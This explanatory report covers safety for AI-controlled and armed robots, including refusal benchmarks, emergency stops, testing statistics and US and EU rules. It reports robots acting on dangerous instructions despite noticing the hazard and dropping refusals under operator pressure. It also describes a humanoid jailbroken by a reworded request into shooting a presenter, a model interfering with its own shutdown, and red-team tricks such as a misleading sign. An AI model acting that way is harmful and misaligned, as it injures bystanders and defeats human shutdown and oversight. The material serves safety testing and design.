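*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests which part of the move from conversation to control makes models act less safely. Alt gave six models eleven household and laboratory tasks in which the instruction was innocent but the scene was dangerous, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. Each task was presented in six ways, from a question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% to 47%.

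The whole increase came from three models with publicly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%.

Astra's result was better than Grover's, but differences between the experiments might have made it easier for Astra to refuse. Alt's robot had a function for speaking to its operator, and the model could stop at any time. Its commands were also whole actions such as "pour", while Grover's were joint movements. Neither experiment isolated the effect of any of these differences.

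In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and then reported the problem. The 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a similar pattern in an earlier benchmark, where many models perceived hazards but did not plan around them.

Some models also reversed their refusals under mild pressure. When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the danger. While controlling the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 cases, but it gave in to the operator in 54 more. Across all the models, most reversals came after the operator's first reassurance. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, partly because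 of mechanical failures.

An impatient supervisor could put the same pressure on a guard robot by telling it that the man at the fence is definitely a burglar. Alt suggests that anyone overriding a refusal should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and that developers should decide who may override the robot.

Attackers can also defeat refusals. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how a research team manipulated a range of AI-controlled robots into hazardous actions without tampering with their hardware.

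### The humanoid with the BB gun

A December 2025 video by the YouTube channel InsideAI made the problem famous. The channel put ChatGPT in charge of a humanoid robot called Max, probably a Unitree G1, and armed it with a BB gun, which Lam (2025) describes as high-velocity in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded*.

The presenter, Jason Howell, invited Max to shoot him, and it declined. It still did not agree when he threatened to switch off all AI, including Max, unless it fired. Max said that its safety features kept it from harming him and, when pressed, that there was no way around them. Howell then reworded his request, and Max immediately agreed and shot him in the chest, according to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*.

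The video is weak evidence of how often this would happen. It shows one stunt by a channel that benefits from a dramatic ending, and there is no count of the team's attempts. A person also helped send commands to the robot. PC Gamer reported that this person did not interfere with the AI's instructions, but a viewer can't check this. ChatGPT's spoken agreement does not fire a gun by itself, and if the helper turned that agreement into a command to fire, a human took part in the shot.

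Max's assurance about its safety features was wrong, whoever sent the final command. A language model generates a description of its own limits as it does any other text, without checking what those limits are, so an owner can't find out whether a robot is safe by asking it.

### What refusals can contribute to a design

Refusal training is worth having. It nearly eliminated completed dangerous tasks in the *HazardArena* test, and it may stop a careless or malicious order that no engineer thought to write a rule against. But it lowers the rate of harm without setting a limit. If a thousand robots each received one dangerous instruction a week and completed 0.4% of them, there would still be about four harmful acts a week. Confirming a rate that low also takes many trials.

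Developers should test refusals on the finished robot, since its control software can change the result as much as the model does. They can also add the question that Grover asked before the first movement. This takes one extra call to the same model, but the robot would have to ask it again as the scene changes, which Grover did not test.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that rules with a clear threshold, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre, don't need a language model. Developers can leave these rules to a safety filter.

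Refusal training would help the guard robot most against a bad order, such as a bored supervisor telling it to spray a passer-by, and much less against a false alarm. If the robot mistakes the deaf employee's phone for a crowbar and concludes that he is about to attack the watchman, a model trained to refuse only unjustified violence may not refuse, because force would appear justified. A model trained to refuse all violence would probably spare him, but neither kind of training can guarantee his safety, so the launcher still needs an interlock.

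## Can a robot be stopped once it has begun to use force?

If a robot's safety filter and trained refusals both fail, a person may still be able to stop it. Factory machines have had emergency stops for decades. The rules for these stops are based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it has stopped, as a lathe is. But a robot that balances on two legs can fall on someone when it stops, and a guard robot that stops no longer protects the people it was guarding.

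### Three ways to stop a machine

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three types of stop defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 (EN 60204-1 in Europe). A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have brought the machine to a standstill, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on even after the machine has stopped. This lets a robot arm keep holding a heavy load in the air, but a wrong command could also set it moving again.

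An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of ISO's emergency-stop standard. Once pressed, the button must stay in until someone resets it by hand at the same place. Resetting it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

Different parts of a robot can stop in different ways. The guard robot's launcher should lose power immediately, because it can't fire without power and cutting the power won't make anything fall over. The wheels could use a category 1 stop if the motors brake harder than friction alone.

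### Keeping the stop out of the software

A robot's emergency stop button has to cut the power or apply the brakes without going through the robot's software, because that software may be the reason someone needs to stop the robot. If the button only sends the software a message, a frozen program may never read it, and an intruder who controls the program can ignore it.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens connects a stop button on an ordinary machine. The button is wired to a safety controller, a small computer that only supervises stops. The controller opens two heavy-duty switches, either of which can cut the power alone, and checks that both still work. Siemens calculates that the whole system should fail dangerously about 7 times in a billion hours, or once in roughly 15,500 years of continuous use.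 That figure is based on component data, so it doesn't account for the chance that nobody can reach the button.

The stop chain contains software, but this is separate from the software that runs the robot. The separation matters more when an AI model controls the robot, because Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown.

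Some robots that perform for the public seem to lack an obvious stop button. In early 2026, a dancing humanoid at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. An employee said someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). TechSpot described a video in which one employee held on to the robot while apparently searching for the controls in a phone app, and two colleagues came to help. The robot may well have had a stop button that they didn't know about, but staff need to be able to find the button to use it in an emergency.

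Emergency stops are also at issue in a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. Its former head of safety alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025, days after he sent detailed written warnings. He had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, according to DDG. Figure called the allegations false and said it dismissed him for poor performance, KMJournal reported.

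### What happens in half a second

Suppose half a second passes between a person noticing the danger and the stop taking effect. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, covers 0.75 metres in that time. If its brakes then slow it by 3 metres per second every second, it travels almost another 0.4 metres before it stops. A gun that fires 600 rounds a minute, or ten a second, fires five more rounds during the half-second delay.

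The watchman will probably take longer than half a second. He may need a second to understand what he is hearing and another to reach the button, and by then the gun has fired another 20 rounds after the shot that alerted him.

A stop therefore limits the harm but seldom prevents the first shot. How much harm it prevents depends on the kind of force. One burst of irritant from the guard robot is enough to injure the deaf employee, and the button can at best save him from a second. If the robot has pinned him against the fence, the injury gets worse with time, so a quick stop could prevent most of it. The robot would also have to back away or go limp, because locking its brakes would keep him pinned.

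Engineers could add a timer to the firing circuit that sounds an alarm for three seconds before the launcher can fire, giving people time to prevent the first shot. The employee may not hear it, but the watchman or a supervisor could press the button. The delay would also make the launcher useless against a man already swinging a crowbar at the watchman.

### The gun at Lohatlha

People may have little time to stop a weapon once it starts firing, as an accident in South Africa shows. On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the army's training centre at Lohatlha were firing eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns in a row, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

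Defence minister Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put the burst at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds. An early press report, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described an officer trying in vain to stop the gun as it emptied its magazine, which would have taken much longer than the burst described in any of the later accounts. If the burst lasted less than a second, nobody could have reacted in time to stop it.

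Lekota said that the crews had set the guns to manual that day, with the barrels clamped in position, though software was an obvious suspect because the gun could aim under computer control. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that an army board of inquiry found a broken mechanical link to the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign.

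The inquiry and the police both ruled out negligence, but Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops appeared to have been missing. These should have kept the gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Young was not part of the inquiry, so his account of what was missing is weaker evidence than its finding about the gearbox. His engineering point is still good, because an end-stop acts when the barrel reaches the edge of its arc, before it points at the next crew, without anyone having to notice a fault.

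### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid robot, suddenly thrashing its limbs while hanging from a frame for a test. Two men dodged the blows, and nobody was hurt. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, one of them moved the suspension, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, an automatically written database entry, says that only a complete power shutdown brought it under control. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, mentions only the adjustment to the support, though the man may have done both.

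The cause is also uncertain. heise online suspected an error in the code, and the OECD's entry attributes it to software that was trying to rebalance the robot. Fourier, another humanoid maker, warns in a manual that lifting its robot off the ground in walking mode may leave the legs uncontrolled. Something similar could have happened to the H1, because a hanging robot can't correct its balance by pushing against the floor. In a separate test, another H1 thrashed until the crane holding it collapsed, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*.

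Switching off the first robot was safe because the frame kept it from falling. A walking humanoid could fall if switched off, so engineers have looked for ways to stop it while it keeps its balance.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried this with the smaller Unitree G1 in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which is a set of light beams, guarded the open side. If someone crossed the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent the robot a radio message, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

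The electronics and the radio message took roughly a tenth of a second, and the robot then needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stand still. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. It would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the radio message took as long as the system allows. If the robot has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down before it can stop, and braking too hard could make it fall.

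These times determine how far away the light curtain has to be. An ISO standard assumes that a person walks in at 1.6 metres per second, so in 1.1 seconds they cover 1.76 metres, which is more than the width of the cell. The standard adds an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the beams detect them. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

If this humanoid carried a gun, a switch that cut the firing circuit as soon as the message arrived would stop the gun in about a tenth of a second. At 600 rounds a minute, the gun would fire one more round, compared with eleven if it kept firing until the robot stood still.

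The bigger problem is that the last step relies on the software that is supposed to stop. Engineers can calculate how often the light curtain and the safety controller will fail, but nobody has established a failure rate for the robot's balancing software. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop to category 1. But as long as the power stays on to keep the robot upright, the stop fits category 2 better, which the emergency stop standard doesn't accept.

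A stop can also fail because it comes at a bad moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a program to predict whether a G1 robot could still stop safely. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They simulated a stop at thousands of moments in these recordings to see whether the robot would reach a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and in simulation most failures were upper-body collisions during the stop.

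In five new runs on the real robot, the program recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones. If the robot stopped at every warning, it would often stop when it was safe to continue. In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. The team argues that more than 99% is enough for a recognised industrial safety level. Ding and colleagues, who include three members of the same team, write that a learned predictor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. This more cautious view is more convincing, because accuracy in a simulation doesn't measure how often the robot's computer or sensors will fail.

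Another approach is to lower the robot before anything goes wrong. Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). A kneeling robot doesn't fall as far if it loses power. But the robot has to detect the person first, and kneeling also requires working software.

Satyress, a California start-up, proposes to lock the joints instead. Its planned rescue robot, Threehalves, would have four legs, a horned head and wrist mounts for tools such as chainsaws. It would stand almost seven feet tall and weigh 240 pounds (109 kg), and a nearby person would control it with a joystick. Air pressure would hold back pins in its joints, and the pins would lock the robot in place if the pressure dropped. A bystander could cause this by piercing an air tank with a knife or a bullet.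 The robot would also have a stop button on its stomach. In The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, a company representative explained that no control software can be guaranteed never to fail.

The idea is sound, since the lock needs neither power nor software and four legs are steadier than two. But a petrol chainsaw would keep running after the joints locked, so the tool would need its own stop. Nobody has tested the design on a complete robot. FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* described a half-built prototype that was a two-person side project, and the company told The Debrief that a commercial version was more than two years away.

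### Dead-man switches and lost radio links

Unlike a stop button, a dead-man switch lets the machine run only while a person holds it, so the machine stops if they let go, faint or die. Retsch, in an encyclopaedia of workplace safety, recommends this principle for people who set up or program industrial robots at close range, so that the robot moves only for as long as it is told to. Many modern versions also stop the machine if the person squeezes too hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

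An operator could hold such a switch to keep the guard robot's launcher armed, but only if the robot can distinguish a released switch from a lost signal or treats both the same way. The usual solution is a timer called a watchdog. The operator's controls send a message many times a second, and if none arrives within a set time, the robot goes to its safe state.

Ding and colleagues tested this by breaking the link to their humanoid in four ways, such as switching off the radio station or disconnecting an antenna, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Their watchdog waited at most 0.19 seconds for a message. In that time, a gun firing 600 rounds a minute would fire about two. Waiting two seconds would allow 20 rounds but cause fewer needless stops when the signal drops out briefly.

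Needless stops are a nuisance. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to a research robot, lists among the causes a disconnected wireless stop device and someone stepping too close while the robot is stationary. It also warns that the robot may still have its old destination after a reset and set off immediately. An armed robot with the same flaw could carry out an old command to fire, so resetting it should erase any unfinished attack and leave the weapon disarmed until a person approves a new attack.

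A robot that becomes safe when it loses its link can also be disabled by anyone with a jammer. A burglar could jam the guard robot before climbing the fence, and an army could jam a whole column of ground robots. Engineers can make jamming harder by adding a cable or a second radio on another frequency. They can also let the robot drive itself back to base with its weapon disarmed, so that the enemy can't collect it. In the warehouse yard, the loss of signal can trigger an alarm that brings a human guard.

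If every shot needs a signal from a person, anyone who blocks the signal also stops the robot from firing. The only way around this is to let the robot fire without the signal, but then the operator can't stop it by radio while the signal is blocked. An army under attack may not accept a launcher that sometimes fails to work, though a warehouse owner can.

### Who may stop an armed robot?

Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, describes an emergency stop as something a single person triggers by hand. That person needs no password or second opinion. This makes sense in a factory, where a mistaken stop only interrupts production. If an armed robot is protecting someone, a mistaken or malicious stop could lead to a death.

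A burglar could press a guard robot's stop button and then attack the watchman. To reduce what he gains, designers could have the button disable the wheels and launcher but leave the cameras, microphone and alarm running, so that pressing it records him and calls for help. Only a guard with a key should be able to reset it. Designers can then let a single person stop the robot, even if several conditions must be met before it starts using force, as with a weapon interlock.

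Spoken commands raise the same problem without anyone having to touch the robot. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) points out that an attacker can misuse the safety warnings that an AI-controlled robot should obey. Filtering them out would also make the robot ignore real warnings. The robot could instead pause briefly when it hears a warning and ask a supervisor to check, but it would still lose that time.

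Another drawback of a button on the robot's body is that the people it is meant to protect have to come within reach of the robot to press it. The deaf employee, with irritant in his eyes, would probably not find it. The watchman could stop the robot from a distance with extra buttons on the walls of the yard, or through a supervisor with a direct line to the launcher's power switch. Ideally, that supervisor is not the person giving the robot its orders, because a guard who has told the robot to spray a passer-by for fun is unlikely to press a stop button.

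No army will fit its robots with a stop button that the enemy can use. The Russian soldiers who held up a cardboard sign in 2025 were in effect asking the robot to stop, but only its operator could stop it. Satyress, by contrast, has told the public how to disable its robot. But *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek article, says these instructions don't automatically make it legal to shoot a malfunctioning robot. That would depend on firearms and workplace laws, and on the risk to people nearby.

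## How can these safeguards be tested before deployment?

Before the guard robot starts its patrols, its owner will want to know how often its safeguards will fail. Engineers have several ways to find out, and each misses problems that another might catch. They usually start by reviewing the design, because an error costs least to correct before anyone builds the robot.

### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone and look for the causes of each. Feng and colleagues name two methods well established in robotics. In a hazard and operability analysis, a team goes through the design part by part and asks what happens if, for example, a signal is too strong, too weak or missing. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team examines commands instead. The table shows the four ways a command can be dangerous, using the guard robot's launcher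 as an example.

| What goes wrong | The command "fire" | The command "disarm" |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The launcher does not fire while a man attacks the watchman | The launcher stays armed after the supervisor releases the switch |
| It comes when it does harm | The robot sprays the deaf employee | The launcher shuts down while the watchman needs it |
| It comes too early or too late | The robot sprays before it has finished its warning | The power goes off just after the shot |
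| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot keeps spraying a man who has put up his hands | The launcher rearms itself after a reset |

The team then asks how each of these could happen. The robot might spray the deaf employee because its software labels his phone "crowbar" and the supervisor, who sees the label next to a blurred picture, approves the shot. The team could respond by hiding the label until the supervisor has recorded what he thinks the object is. That change is very easy to make, and the team can discover it without running a trial.

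Because the analysis starts from the harm, it can lead to a safeguard even if nobody guesses the right cause. At Lohatlha, engineers who asked what would happen if the gun swung towards the neighbouring crew would have wanted an end-stop, whether they feared bad software or a broken pin.

But a team can list only the dangers that someone thinks of, and the analysis gives no failure rate. Teams can also miss dangers when they divide up the work. Feng and colleagues warn against assessing accidental faults separately from deliberate attacks, because an attacker's laser and an accidental reflection can blind the same sensor in the same way.

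### Simulation

Engineers can run the robot's software in a virtual copy of the warehouse yard and simulate thousands of nights in a single night. They can vary the light, the weather and what people wear or carry. They can also introduce faults, such as a frozen camera picture or a lost radio link. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a robot recovers from such faults, how long recovery takes and how fast its interlocks respond.

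They also call for "closed-loop" tests, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next, unlike in a test built from a fixed set of pictures. For example, if the robot turns its launcher towards a man, he may run, and the robot may then mistake his running for an attack, even if it judged the first picture correctly.

Simulation is only as good as its model of the world. Researchers still struggle to get AI models trained in simulation to behave as intended in real surroundings, a problem commonly called the "reality gap" (Perlo and colleagues). Simulated rain, for example, leaves no drops on the camera lens unless a programmer has included them. The simulated people are a bigger weakness, because nobody understands how a frightened or drunk person behaves in front of an armed robot well enough to program that behavior.

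Simulators are better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because they can understate how often a robot fails. Engineers can check for this by repeating some of the simulated cases in a real yard. If the robot fails in 2% of the cases in simulation and 10% of the same cases outdoors, its other simulated results are probably too good as well.

### Dummies and volunteers

Testers can fire a real weapon at a human-shaped dummy. Sensors in the dummy can measure how hard the robot hits or how much irritant reaches the eyes. Testers can also repeat a shot hundreds of times as the robot drives over gravel, to check whether its projectiles still land within the 10-centimetre circle in the UN guidance.

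A dummy reveals much less about the robot's judgement. It does not flinch, shout or change its mind. A heat-sensing camera may not register room-temperature plastic as a person, and an AI model may classify it as a doll. A robot that sprays a mannequin might therefore still hold back from spraying a human, and if it doesn't spray the mannequin, it might have failed to detect it. One company has promoted drones for schools by showing them attacking mannequins, which demonstrates that the drones can reach a target but not whether they would choose the right one.

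Engineers need volunteers for tests of judgement. They can empty the launcher and fit a lamp that lights up whenever the robot would have fired. Some volunteers play employees and others play burglars, carrying phones, umbrellas, crutches and crowbars. Some should be deaf. Letting the volunteers improvise helps, because they will do things that no engineer would have scripted, such as raising a phone towards the robot to film it. The person supervising the robot should not know who is playing which part.

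Even good staged trials differ from real confrontations. Participants know that they are safe, as did the volunteers in the studies of security robots. Those who play attackers may also make the attack more obvious than a real attacker would. The proportion of attackers is also unrealistic, since half the volunteers may play attackers, while a real guard robot might meet hundreds of employees for every attacker.

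One partial remedy is to let the robot patrol the real yard without a launcher while its software records each moment when it would have fired. Engineers can then compare these records with what people were doing. This "shadow" trial includes real employees, real weather and a realistic proportion of harmless people. It includes few attacks, though, so engineers can learn how often the robot would hurt the wrong person but little about whether it would protect the watchman. People may also behave differently once they see a launcher.

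### Letting outsiders attack the safeguards

Random trials are bad at finding rare weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one. For example, a robot might mistake a person for empty ground whenever he wears a jacket with a certain pattern. Ordinary volunteers would almost never wear that jacket, but a burglar who knew about the flaw would wear it every time.

Makers can ask outside testers, often called a red team, to try to make the safeguards fail. These testers might shine lasers into the sensors, jam the radio, give the AI model instructions meant to bypass its restrictions, or plug a laptop into the maintenance port. Perlo and colleagues warn that when a robot's AI model handles pictures and words together, an attacker could design a scene or an instruction that defences built for pictures or words alone would miss. To test the guard robot for this, a red team might put up a sign in the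 yard reading "Training area: all persons are actors" and check whether it changes how the robot treats people.

A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one may mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the testers had only a week and no access to the software. The number of successful attacks also cannot be turned into a failure rate, because testers, unlike ordinary visitors, are trying to make the safeguard fail. After the maker has fixed a weakness, the same testers should try again, because a robot that has been fixed to detect people in one patterned jacket may still miss someone in a slightly different one.

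### How many trials are enough?

If a robot passes every trial, its failure rate may still be well above zero. Let p be the chance of a failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

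(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If each trial takes ten minutes to set up and run, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one crew.

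With one failure in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, and testers would need roughly 475 trials with only one failure to get it below 1%.

A few tests can usefully show that a safeguard works as designed, but they cannot show that it almost always works. When engineers at Siemens broke the radio link to their humanoid 12 times, it stopped safely every time. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

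The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 volunteers each walk up to the robot ten times, there are 300 trials. But if the robot's mistakes depend entirely on a person's build or way of walking, those trials provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is close to 10% instead of 1%.

Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its software in 300 trials each, and every version has a real failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version gets through all its trials without a failure, just by luck, is about 63%. If the company publishes only that result, the robot will look safer than it is. The company should announce in advance which version it will test and how many trials it will run, and report every attempt.

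The most serious problem is that the formula covers only the conditions the testers tried. If one real encounter in 200 involved someone carrying a wet, reflective umbrella, and the robot wrongly fired in half of those cases, it would fail about once in 400 encounters. The robot could still have passed 30,000 trials if no volunteer had carried such an umbrella, and its real failure rate would be 25 times the limit the trials seemed to establish.

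### What a software update does to the result

A test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. Updating an AI model can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the purpose of the update, and engineers usually can't predict which ones. For example, a new version that recognises crowbars better might also start to mistake walking sticks for crowbars.

A company that updates its robots every month can't repeat two and a half years of trials each time. It can rerun the old trials in simulation and a sample of them in the yard, which would catch large changes but not a rise from 1 failure in 10,000 trials to 5. Robots that keep learning after delivery are even harder to test, because their behaviour can change without an update. Perlo and colleagues list continuous learning among the features that strain existing methods of safety testing.

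The simplest way to keep test results valid after an update is to prevent updates from changing the most important safeguard. If the company can update the software that interprets camera images but not the firing interlock, the tests of the interlock still apply.

### Why a simple interlock needs fewer trials

Suppose the guard robot's firing circuit runs through three switches in a row: a key held by a guard, a button held down by the operator, and a contact that closes only when the launcher points into a permitted arc. The launcher should get power only when all three are closed. The switches have eight possible combinations of open and closed, so an engineer can try them all in a few minutes.

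The engineer can also check what happens when a switch breaks. Each of the three switches can stick open or closed, which makes six possible faults. Trying all eight combinations with each fault adds 48 checks, for a total of 56. These checks cover every possible state of the circuit with up to one stuck switch, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate from a sample.

Engineers cannot test software that interprets camera pictures on every possible picture. Even a black-and-white picture only 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers have to test a sample and hope that the rest resemble it.

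The 56 checks have limits too. An inspector still has to confirm that the robot contains the circuit in the drawing and that no stray wire leads around the switches. Switches also wear out, which a test on a new robot won't reveal. To estimate how often they will fail, engineers use records of how often the same components have failed in other machines, as Siemens did for its stop button. Siemens calculated a rate of about 7 dangerous failures in a billion hours. To confirm that rate by testing one finished circuit, engineers would have to run it for nearly 49,000 years without a failure.

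The checks also cannot establish whether the people operating the key and the button have good reason to fire. A buyer can therefore be far more certain that a robot cannot fire by itself than that it will fire only at the right people. If the robot has no launcher, a visual inspection is enough to confirm that it cannot fire.

### What the US military requires

The main American rule on testing such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot.

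Senior officials must review most kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops them and again before troops receive them. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If they change the weapon later, they must test it again to make sure its safety features still work.

The directive doesn't require the senior review for weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator, so an American version of Ukraine's remote-controlled robots wouldn't need it. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon.

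The directive is also only department policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of it into law as part of the annual defence bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

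According to the same article, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. In its draft, the committee tries to make the phrase more specific by requiring that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The draft also requires fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give the system's controllers adequate data and record how it selected targets.

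After an incident, the records could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya. The ability to end an attack or take manual control would help less if the weapon were fast or its radio link were jammed.

The draft's strongest-sounding provision is weaker than it looks. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described it as essentially a ban on using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". How much this forbids depends on the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has caused trouble since 2012. The draft's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is much clearer.

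Less-lethal force might fall outside the ban on lethal force, but Congress could easily include it elsewhere. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), parts of which went into the committee's draft, defines the use of force as "kinetic lethal or non-lethal military force against a target". That definition would cover a soldier's robot firing rubber bullets. It is less clear whether an irritant spray counts as "kinetic".

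### Who would do the testing, and with what money?

The committee's draft makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for realistic testing. This office checks whether weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops, and it is separate from the programmes that buy them. It would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and seldom fail.

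But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported, just as the office would take on one of the hardest testing jobs in the department. Trials with live opponents are expensive, so the office would probably run fewer of them and rely more on simulation or the manufacturer's data. The committee also proposed a new military command for robots, which would have some authority to test, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). However, that command would also use the robots and may be in a hurry to get them.

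The draft would also set up a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could partly make up for small trials. If a hundred units each use a robot for a month, they will meet far more unusual situations than a test crew can invent, and a report of a near miss in one unit could warn the others. South Africa got no such warning before the accident at Lohatlha. But a repository depends on honest reporting, and it collects evidence only after deployment.

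In the House of Representatives, the committee's version instead called for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and for an update of the policy on autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The update would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps people plan attacks, choose targets or match weapons to them, according to the magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and said the US military had used such software heavily in planning strikes on Iran.

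The House proposal fills a gap in testing. A remote-controlled robot may pass every test, but if an untested program produces the list its operator picks targets from, the tests don't cover the part most likely to be wrong.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to take up the committee's version had failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has separate sections on autonomous weapons policy and on human oversight of the use of force, but the full Senate had not debated them by late July.

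On 8 December both chambers released versions of a final bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said its text was negotiated from its own draft and the House bill, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that disagreements remained. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes regional test hubs and changes to an alternative testing route for some programmes.

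The Senate committee's announcement did not mention the rules for autonomous weapons, and negotiators can drop or rewrite what either chamber proposed. The June requirements were still proposals, and Directive 3000.09 remained in force. In June, the same committee also received Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill on the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

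### Civilian robots in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines sold in the EU, including household and warehouse robots. Manufacturers must assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements and document how they did so.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body has to examine safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A household humanoid that uses such software to recognise a child and stop would probably need the outside examination. It is debatable whether this requirement also applies to a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. If a conventional sensor stops the robot instead, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment, even if an AI model controls everything else the robot does.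 This gives manufacturers a good reason to build simple safeguards, but it also means that outsiders might never test the AI model's decisions.

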